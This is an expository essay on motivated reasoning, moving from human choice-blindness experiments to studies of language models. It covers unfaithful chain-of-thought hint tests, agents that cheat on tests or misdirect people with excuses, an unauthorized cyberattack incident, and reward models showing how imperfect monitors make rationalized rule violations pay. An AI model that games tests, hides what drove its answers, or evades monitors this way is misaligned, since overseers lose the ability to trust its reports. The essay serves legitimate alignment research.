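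The raters might have missed subtler signs, so in 2006 Johansson and colleagues analysed a new set of explanations by computer. They ran the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing the detected swaps and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. For about half of these explanations, the experimenter had nodded and asked follow-up questions to keep people talking for up to a minute. Those explanations averaged 97 words, compared with 20 for the rest.

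The researchers measured hedging words, pauses, laughter, word length, tense and several features that other psychologists had linked to lying. They found two differences, both in the long explanations. People used slightly more nouns when explaining real choices (8.9% of words, compared with 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7%, compared with 3.7%). Neither difference appeared in the explanations from the 2005 experiment. With around fifty comparisons, two or three differences this large would be expected by chance, and neither was statistically significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons.

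Fluency, length and expressed confidence, which a listener might use to judge an explanation, did not reveal which explanations were about a choice the speaker had never made. The methods may have missed a difference, but they were sensitive enough to find more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations.

The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard, commenting on the 2006 paper, thought that people might explain their real choices in the same way that they explain choices they never made. Johansson and colleagues had earlier mentioned a more radical reading, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting needs special evidence. The similarity between the two kinds of explanation does not establish the radical reading, because the experiment did not independently check why anyone preferred the face they really chose.

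### Swapped opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same approach with moral opinions, which matter more to most people than a preference between two strangers' faces. They asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with moral statements on a paper survey attached to a clipboard. As participants turned the page, a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard pulled away part of the survey and exposed a new version underneath. Two statements now had the opposite meaning, but the participants' ratings were unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email might now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

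Most of the reversals went undetected, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. This is a share of participants, so it is not directly comparable with the 13% and 26% above, which are shares of swaps. It does imply that at most 69% of the reversals went undetected. Many participants also argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such reversals have lasting effects. They asked 140 people about political issues and secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite side. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they rated the issues again later in the session and a week later, their attitudes had moved toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger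 in the group that had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people showed the same pattern.

This resembles the case of the debaters in the last section, who came to believe the side they had been assigned, except that here people thought they were explaining a view they already held. The result suggests that people may later rely on reasons they made up.

Other evidence suggests that people do not simply forget what they originally thought. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a 10-point scale. The researchers then moved three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when they were told that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3% of cases. This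 result is compatible with that of Strandberg and colleagues, who asked for a new rating rather than the old one, because people can remember an earlier opinion after changing their mind.

### Did people really miss the swaps?

Someone who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants chose between pictures on a computer screen. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer later showed them the picture they had rejected, and they looked at it for up to five seconds before explaining their choice. At the end, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

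In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. They later picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported (83%). Their pupils had widened more on unreported swaps than on trials with no swap. Ten people never reported a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had assumed the swaps were part of the procedure. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen.

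If those eight knew they had chosen the other picture, they were not confabulating but, like Swati, giving a good reason rather than saying what caused their choice.

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in the original studies, and the results were less clear. The 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time but later picked out only 20 of the 68 they had not reported (29%). This was still better than guessing, since they wrongly picked only about 9% of the unswapped pairs. Their pupils widened even on swaps they neither reported nor picked out later.

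The table shows how much detection rates vary with the task and the method of counting.

| Experiment | People | What changed | What counted as detection | Swaps detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | 118 | Printed faces | Any sign at the time | 13% |
| The same | 118 | Printed faces | Any sign at the time or correct pick afterwards | At most 26% |
| Sagana and colleagues | 88 | Ratings of faces | Noticing the altered rating | About 59% |
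| Grassi and colleagues | 41 | Colour photographs on a screen | Spoken report at the time | 56% |
| The same | 41 | Colour photographs on a screen | Correct pick afterwards | 84% |
| Grassi and colleagues | 23 | Faces on a screen | Spoken report at the time | 60% |
| The same | 23 | Faces on a screen | Correct pick afterwards | 43% |

Grassi and colleagues regard their results as conclusive evidence that people often notice swaps and keep quiet. The evidence from the colour photographs is strong, because people could say which pairs had changed and why they had not spoken up. The pupil measurements alone are weaker evidence. An earlier study also found that pupils widened on unreported swaps, but the researchers attributed this to mental effort and thought that people were unaware of the change. Wider pupils suggest that the brain responded differently to the swapped picture, but the person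 may not have known what was wrong.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the original card trick. Participants at a computer could easily blame an unexpected picture on a malfunction or on pressing the wrong key. When someone seems to hand you the card you just pointed to, it is reasonable to trust the card over your memory. You may also be reluctant to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Grassi and colleagues think people probably noticed some of the card swaps too, but they did not test this.

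People also seem to notice more swaps when they know or care about the options. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of the swaps. In Grassi and colleagues' own experiments, people reported swaps more often when they had been confident in their choice. Choice blindness may therefore be most common when people have little reason to prefer either option and have to invent an explanation.

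### When are people's explanations accurate?

In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that what people say they are thinking during a task is useful evidence of how they think. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head, for example, can say "carry the two" because the thought is in their mind at that moment. When people are asked afterwards why they did something, the information may be gone or may never have been conscious, in which case they infer an answer. Most of the experiments above asked for explanations afterwards. Later tests of both methods found that people who described their thinking only afterwards forgot or invented a good deal of it.

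Better questions may help people recall more. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the swapped-face experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interview made them better at knowing which face they had chosen, but it is less clear that it helped them know why, since describing a choice in detail could also help them remember the face.

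Testing whether people know why they chose something requires an independent estimate of their reasons. Adam Morris and colleagues obtained one by having people make many choices between options that differed in several ways. Suppose someone is choosing between flats. A simple model of the choice gives each flat a score:

score = (weight on rent × how cheap it is) + (weight on size × how large it is) + (weight on location × how central it is)

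The person tends to choose the flat with the higher score. After enough choices, a researcher can work out which weights best predict them, and then ask the person how much each feature mattered. If the person says rent mattered most, but their choices depended mostly on size, their account is wrong.

Morris and colleagues found that people's reports were partly accurate, and more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's work would suggest. One likely reason is that the features were in plain view and people were deliberately comparing them, whereas few shoppers think about where a pair of stockings lies on a table. People also weigh the same features differently, so they could not have learned their own weights from a general theory of how people choose flats. They could still have inferred some of those weights by noticing which flats they kept choosing, as an attentive observer could.

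## Do models defend answers they reached for other reasons?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question twice, and it won't remember the first time. In the hint test, they use this to find out what caused a particular answer, which nobody could do for individual shoppers in the stocking experiment.

Most of the models described below had already been trained to be helpful or to reason better in general. But nobody had trained them toward the particular conclusions the researchers tested, so their behaviour shows what models do before anyone rewards a favoured answer.

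### The hint test

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the hint test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They added misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as a statement that an expert favoured one of the answers. The cues often changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out just to be brief.

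Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, including some from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, another model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The table shows the results for five of the hints.

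| What the hint told the model | Switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gave this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

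The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to an expert or to their own earlier answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have been updated. A second grading method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale words, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. Many chains of thought probably mentioned the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion had decided the answer.

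In some cases, a model may also have failed to mention a hint because it changed its answer for an unrelated reason. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 cases, or about 3% of the time. If unrelated switches were that common with the other hints, they would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches that followed the "earlier conversation" hint.

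Reasoning models usually write a separate reply to the user after their chain of thought. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its replies. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short reply would leave out most of the reasoning regardless. Either way, someone who read only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

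Acknowledgement rates were also low on mathematics and logic problems. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), GPT-4o acknowledged hints 5% to 16% of the time and Gemini 2 Flash 22% to 56%, depending on the set of problems.

### Is it wrong to follow a hint?

A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model may be right to change its answer when a professor disagrees. Suppose a model thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is A and divides the rest equally among B, C and D. A professor who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B rises from about 17% to 71%, and the model should switch. If the model had started out 95% sure of A, it should have kept its answer, because A would still be 80% likely.

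Following the hint is therefore not enough to show motivated reasoning. The problem arises when the model then defends the hinted answer with facts about the subject. The hinted answers in Young's test were wrong, so such a defense almost certainly contains a mistake. It might still persuade a reader who doesn't know about the professor, even though the model actually chose the answer because an expert had endorsed it.

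Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint that changed the answer may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The three small models they tested failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of such cases. They had the models write many chains of thought for each question and calculated how often at least one of 16 would mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, the figure was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a data tag or a visual marker, writing more chains made little difference.

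These results show that the models could sometimes report the professor's influence, but a high figure for 16 attempts is compatible with a low figure for one. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains of thought, the chance that at least one of 16 will mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user normally sees one chain of thought, and 87% of the time it would not mention the hint. (The automatic judge also caught only 31% of the chains that really did mention the hint, so the measured rates are rough.)

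Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry its influence. They took the reasoning a model wrote after seeing the hint and inserted it after the same question without the hint. They compared two effects:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, new reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

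Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the hinted answer, and the "new" reasoning is what it wrote after seeing the hint. If replacing only the reasoning raises P from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, meaning that the hint changed the reasoning and the changed reasoning made the hinted answer more likely. This looks more like motivated reasoning than post-hoc rationalization, where the reasoning makes no difference to the answer. With the data tag, which gives the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

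But an indirect effect could appear even if the model chose its answer before it started writing. If it had already settled on B, a page of arguments for B could still make B more likely when inserted after a new copy of the question. To find out whether the answer came first, researchers have to look inside the model, for example with probes.

### Contradictory answers

Models also defend inconsistent answers when nobody has given them a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions and asked 15 models each question ten times. Each pair made the same comparison in both orders, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A, so the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other.

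In one example, researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, this time arguing that the comparison makes little sense for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. In other cases, models gave a film different release dates in the two versions of a question, so the same answer seemed right both times.

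Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean toward yes or no by at least 5 points, and its errors on the question it got wrong more often had to be in the direction of that lean. The last two conditions help distinguish a general preference for yes or no from ignorance about a particular film or river.

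OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two of 4,834 pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 1,024. With the higher limit, it made up reasons to answer yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

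If a general tendency to answer "no" determines which facts the model brings up, its reasoning is motivated. But the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues consider rationalization more likely, partly because some models kept their facts consistent for one version of a question and changed them for the other. They say they have not definitively established whether the answer or the facts came first.

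### Assigned identities

The political experiments on people relied on participants who already had a side. Researchers can give a model a side by assigning it a persona, which means telling it to answer as a particular kind of person. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas that varied in four political and demographic attributes. The models judged whether news headlines were true or false and interpreted numerical results from scientific studies, both tasks taken from research on people.

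Assigning personas to models made them up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The effect was larger when models interpreted numerical evidence about gun control. Those with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret it correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. A 90% increase would, for example, take a model from 40% correct to 76%. Typical effects were smaller than these maximums. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

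This resembles the card experiments, in which people reasoned better or worse depending on whether they liked the conclusion. But a model told to answer as a conservative or a liberal may be imitating one, and a good imitation would include that person's mistakes. The failure of the debiasing prompts fits either explanation, since the model still had its persona while following them.

Personas can also harm reasoning when they give the model no reason to prefer a particular answer. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), an earlier study, gave GPT-3.5 reasoning tests under different personas. On the great majority of the tests that showed bias, the model scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person. A stereotype about who is good at reasoning would explain this better than a preferred answer would.

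Models without assigned personas do not seem to reproduce human motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four experiments on political opinions with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. Pate and colleagues gave models the same information and instructions, then checked whether their opinions changed across conditions as people's had. They found no strong correlation for any model. Many models declined to answer so often that the researchers left them out of some comparisons. The result is not very surprising, because reminding a model of its party can have little effect if it has no party.

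### Sticking to an earlier answer

A model can also become committed to an answer by giving it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then offered advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They sometimes hid the model's first answer from it by replacing the answer with "xx".

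Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it was shown its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it wasn't. Showing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information about the question. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview showed the same pattern, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

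The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. A rational reasoner would be swayed more by another model's answer than by seeing its own again, because only the other model's answer is new evidence. In an easy task about even numbers, Gemma changed the answer it was shown 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its first answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when the answer was really its own, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

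Gemma responded to advice less like a person engaged in motivated reasoning. The students who read about the death penalty were harder on evidence they disliked, but Gemma gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer and hears the opposite answer from a source that is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 63%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, which in this example would take it to about 37%. It gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made models too deferential.

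People's opinions can also shift toward something they said earlier, as in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with the boring task. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, which people can reduce by changing those beliefs. People usually change their attitudes more if they think they acted freely.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same effect in GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject, then asked it to rate Putin using its broad knowledge and to ignore the essay. Its ratings moved strongly toward the position it had argued. They then ran a second experiment with 900 conversations. In some, they ordered it to write a particular essay. In others, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.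 The table shows how far its ratings moved from those given after the unrelated essay, in standard deviations.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Against Putin | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Lehr and colleagues interpret the difference between the columns as a sign of something that functions like a human self. They checked whether the model had written better essays when it could choose, and found that differences in essay quality did not explain the result.

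Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that a model predicts its next words from all the text in its context, so any essay about Putin could affect the rating. They repeated the first experiment three times, with the essay sometimes written by the model and sometimes supplied by the user. The ratings moved toward the essay in both cases, so the shift can occur even when the model has done nothing it needs to justify.

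This is a good explanation of the basic shift, but Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between ordered and chosen essays. They point out that small changes in wording often have large and unexpected effects on models, which could also explain the result of that comparison. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues say in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that new data invalidate the criticism, and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient.

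The latitude experiment provides better evidence that authorship matters, because the bias disappeared when the researchers changed who had supposedly given the answer. This result still doesn't show that the model has a self to protect. People often stand by an answer they have just given, and a model trained on their conversations could learn to do the same.

### Could these habits come from human text?

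Some evidence suggests that rationalization begins when models learn to predict human writing, which is full of people defending what they have already said. Arcuschin and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that had only been trained to predict text. It gave contradictory answers on 3.25% of the question pairs, compared with 2.09% for a related model further trained to follow instructions. Reward for pleasing users cannot explain the first model's contradictions, because its training included no such reward.

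Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied the origins of 32 biases known from research on people. They took two models that had first learned from different text and trained each on the examples of good responses originally used for the other. Models that shared their initial training had more similar biases than models that shared only the later examples, which suggests that the biases came more from the initial training than from the examples.

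The later training still had a large effect on some biases, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, which runs from −1 to 1, Google's T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original instruction training, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. The two models differed in design, so the experiment does not isolate the influence of the text they learned from, and it did not involve reward training. But it does mean that a researcher who finds a rewarded model rationalizing needs to test the same model from before reward training, since it may already have been rationalizing then.

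## How could reward teach a model to argue for a conclusion?

A language model writes its reasoning and its answer as one text, so rewarding only the answer can also teach the model to argue for that answer. The strength of this effect depends on how often each kind of reasoning leads to the rewarded answer.

### How the reasoning gets credit for the answer

Suppose a model reads a question x, writes a chain of thought c and then gives an answer a. The probability of the whole response is the probability of the chain, π(c|x), times the probability of the answer once the chain is there, π(a|x,c). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. In the simplest kind of reward training, each response changes the model in proportion to

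(R − b) ∇[log π(c|x) + log π(a|x,c)]

Here R is the reward and b is a baseline, usually the average reward for responses to the same question. The symbol ∇ is the change to the network's internal numbers that would most quickly increase the quantity after it. The model becomes more likely to write the same chain and answer again if the response earns more than the baseline, and less likely if it earns less.

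The trainer works out R from the answer alone, but R − b multiplies the term for the chain as well. A single chain can lead to different answers on different attempts, so what matters in the long run is how well it does on average. Researchers call this its advantage:

advantage of a chain = average reward after that chain − average reward over all chains

Take the gambling model again, and suppose a scorer gives it 1 point for recommending the gamble and 0 otherwise, although its instructions forbid gambles. (Trainers would rarely create such a conflict on purpose, but a scorer that checks only results can create one by accident.) In 10% of its chains of thought, the model argues that the gamble is really allowed, and it then recommends the gamble 90% of the time. In the other 90%, it takes the rule seriously and recommends the gamble only 20% of the time. The average reward is

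0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

The advantage is 0.9 − 0.27 = +0.63 for arguing that the gamble is allowed, and 0.2 − 0.27 = −0.07 for taking the rule seriously. Training therefore makes the model more likely to produce that argument, though nobody has scored or read it. The best-and-worst training that Howe and Carroll used also treats each response as a whole, so it credits the reasoning in the same way.

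### Why not just ignore the rule?

A model could also earn the reward by writing that it will gamble regardless of the instructions. Suppose it writes this in 1% of its chains and argues that the gamble is allowed in 9%, and that both kinds of chain lead to the gamble 90% of the time. The average reward is still 0.27, and both kinds have an advantage of +0.63.

To make the arithmetic easier, the table assumes a cruder form of training. After each round, the trainer discards every response that earned no reward and trains the model to imitate the rest. The table also assumes that each chain keeps leading to the gamble as often as it did at the start.

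| Round | Argues that the gamble is allowed | Openly ignores the rule | Takes the rule seriously | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 67% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 62% | 7% | 31% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 82% | 9% | 9% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.88 |

After four rounds the model almost never takes the rule seriously, and it mostly rationalizes. The outcome reward is the same for rationalizing and open disregard, so rationalizing is nine times as common only because it was nine times as common at the start. If the starting shares had been reversed, the model would have ended up mostly disregarding the rule openly.

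Real training procedures preserve or exaggerate such a head start. Many add a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, as in the version of the formula in *Controllable AI* (2026). With this penalty, two chains that earn equal reward keep their original ratio even if training succeeds perfectly. Without it, the ratio can grow, because training has more chances to strengthen the chain the model writes more often. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the AI safety research group Geodesic describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" in a simplified model of how a network's initial tendencies affect its reward training.

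If models do rationalize more often than they openly disobey, it must be because rationalizing was more common to begin with or because it earns the reward more reliably.

### Habits from human text

People who break a rule often explain why it didn't apply to them, and they rarely say they are breaking it for gain. A model that has learned to predict their writing will probably do the same. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that models learn to imitate text written by people with goals of their own, so they pick up patterns that carry those goals. He adds that this requires no humanlike intent.

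Reward training can then select from these patterns. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that such training can teach a model which strategies to use for which problems, drawing on strategies it had already seen in its earlier data. Choosing the right strategy sometimes mattered more than getting better at one. If the same is true of excuses, rewarding a model for gambles would not have to teach it how to make excuses for them.

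Models' excuses for cheating can look like the ones people give. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models worked on programs where a test contradicted the written specification. Five cheated to satisfy the test. Some called the tests "the source of truth", and some treated the rule against cheating as meant for "the normal case". The paper compares these excuses with the accounts that Gresham Sykes and David Matza collected from human offenders in 1957. Matza later described people who accept a norm in general but suspend it in their own situation.

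The models' excuses resemble human ones, but reward training could have favoured them because they worked. All seven models had presumably been through such training, so the resemblance does not prove that the excuses came from human text.

### Staying consistent with the instructions

Developers train most models to follow instructions, so chains of thought that state an intention to disobey should be rare. A model that has written "this breaks the rule" may also then obey the rule after all, because similar text in its training data usually continues that way. An argument that the gamble is allowed wouldn't push the model back toward obeying.

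Suppose open disregard leads to the gamble only 50% of the time instead of 90%. Its advantage falls to about +0.23, while the advantage of rationalizing stays at about +0.63. After four rounds of the crude training above, rationalizing would be about 94 times as common as open disregard, instead of nine times. A pure outcome reward would then favour rationalizing, because the model's earlier training had made rationalizing the more reliable way to reach the rewarded answer.

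*Trilemma* (2026) gives examples of models reinterpreting a standard they seem to accept. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) has to assign people to jobs. Alice and Carol have each privately refused to work with Bob, and the agent tells others that one of them is especially well suited to a different job. In some runs, the agent first recognizes in its reasoning that the claim would be a contradiction, then calls it truthful or defensible. In another example, the agent acknowledges that a statement is false, then concludes that the statement is "not a lie".

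About half of the runs in which agents misdirected people contained motivated reasoning of this general kind. In most of the others, the agent raised no objection or simply acknowledged the problem. So models sometimes disregard their instructions openly, and don't always need to make their actions fit them.

### Graders who prefer a good argument

Rationalizing also earns more if the person or model giving the score responds to the argument. Human raters usually see a written reply, and a reply that explains why the treasure path is the safe choice will probably score better than one that admits to ignoring the instructions. Bengio notes that raters can be flattered or deceived, which gives a model trained on their approval a reason to produce whatever persuades them. (In the evolutionary theories of human reasoning, too, people benefit from arguments that persuade others.)

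Raters can also influence which conclusions a model argues for. People tend to check a claim that surprises them more carefully than one they expect. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyses a company that advertises its AI as more precise than it is and loses something each time a user checks a report. The best reports for the company to imitate then follow the distribution

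g(y) = p(y) × e^(−D × α(y)) / Z

where p(y) is how often a source as good as advertised would give report y, α(y) is the chance that the user checks it, and D is the cost of a check. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two reports that the better source would give equally often. If users check the expected one 10% of the time and the surprising one 50% of the time, and D is 2, the company does best to give the expected report about 2.2 times as often. The extra checking is reasonable, but the company gains by telling users what they already believe.

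This model covers reports but not the reasoning behind them. But if a reward worked the same way, it would favour conclusions close to the reader's existing beliefs, and training on it would, by the formula at the start of this section, strengthen whatever reasoning led to those conclusions.

### Reasoning left over from early training

Reasoning can remain in a model's responses after it has stopped affecting the answer. Some researchers call this vestigial reasoning, after the organs that animals inherit but no longer use.

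Post-hoc rationalization can arise because reward changes the answers as well as the chains. Sometimes the gambling model takes the rule seriously but recommends the gamble anyway. Such a response earns 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 more than the baseline, so training makes the gamble more likely after serious reasoning too. Suppose that by the second round in the table, the model has learned to recommend the gamble 90% of the time whatever it has written. Every chain then has an advantage of zero, so training no longer pushes the model to write any of them more or less often. In about 62% of its chains, the model will still argue that the gamble is allowed, although deleting the argument would no longer change the recommendation. Motivated reasoning has then become post-hoc rationalization, though the wording may be the same.

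Researchers saw something like this in a model they rewarded for approving or rejecting loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. After training, the model made mostly the same decisions even when they prevented it from writing any reasoning.

The same process can favour chains that leave out the real cause. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve only applicants with a negative income. A chain that mentions income will usually argue for approving people who earn more, and so lose the reward. Chains about the applicant's job or the loan's purpose will do better, even though neither has anything to do with the rule. The model ends up deciding by income while writing about something else, without having to plan to hide anything. In the gambling example, a model might likewise stop mentioning the instruction because mentioning it often led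 to obeying it.

A length penalty would probably remove much of this useless text. Some researchers worry that it would also teach models to pack more meaning into fewer words, which could make their reasoning harder to follow.

Leftover reasoning explains why a model might keep rationalizing after the rationalizations no longer have any effect, but not why they became common. It therefore works best in combination with one of the other explanations.

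### When breaking a rule pays

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) starts with an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack connected with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model seemed to understand the safety instructions it was breaking. Baum argues that we should expect this behavior from training that rewards an agent for completing a mission and penalizes it only when an imperfect monitor detects a violation.

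To see the incentive, suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing its mission. It succeeds 20% of the time if it respects a safety rule and 90% of the time if it breaks the rule. The monitor catches violations with probability d, and the agent loses 2 points if caught.

average reward for respecting the rule = 0.2

average reward for breaking the rule = 0.9 − 2d

Breaking the rule earns more reward on average than following it whenever d is less than 0.35. A monitor that catches a third of violations would therefore fall just short of removing the incentive.

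Baum argues that in these conditions, reward can favour an "instrumental interpretation" of safety rules, in which the agent treats a rule as an obstacle to get around rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote it wanted. Reward can favour motivated reasoning for a similar reason, even when it does not directly evaluate the reasoning. In the gambling example, a chain of thought based on a narrow reading of the rule leads to the profitable action more often than one based on the rule's purpose, so reward reinforces it more.

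A monitor that looks only at what the agent did will catch rationalization and open disregard equally often, so this still does not separate the two. The difference appears if the monitor also reads an explanation. Suppose it catches 20% of violations that come with a plausible argument and 60% of those the agent openly admits to. The average reward is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for rationalizing, 0.2 for respecting the rule, and 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 for open disregard. Such a monitor discourages open violations but makes rationalized ones the best option.

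Baum doubts that separate training in good behaviour would solve the problem, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in one and not the other. More training may even reduce safety by making the agent better at evading the monitor.

The analysis assumes that violations earn more reward on average and that the agent tries them often enough during training for the reward to reinforce them. A particular training run may never find the behaviour that would score best. The cheating experiment also shows that rules can strongly influence trained models. With one added sentence saying which instruction took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. In the matching attempts without that sentence, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. If those models had learned to treat every rule as an obstacle, one more sentence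 should not have made so much difference. They may have been exploiting an ambiguity, or they may have been unsure what the user wanted.

### Which habits spread?

Two other recent papers describe mathematically how reward training changes a model's habits, including habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of some trait in a population. In its simplest form:

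change in the trait's average = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward

Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. In the gambling example, let the trait be 1 if a response argues that the gamble is allowed and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance is 0.09 × 0.9 − 0.09 × 0.27 = 0.0567, and dividing by 0.27 gives 0.21. The share of rationalizing responses should therefore rise from 9% to 30%, as it does in the first round of the table.

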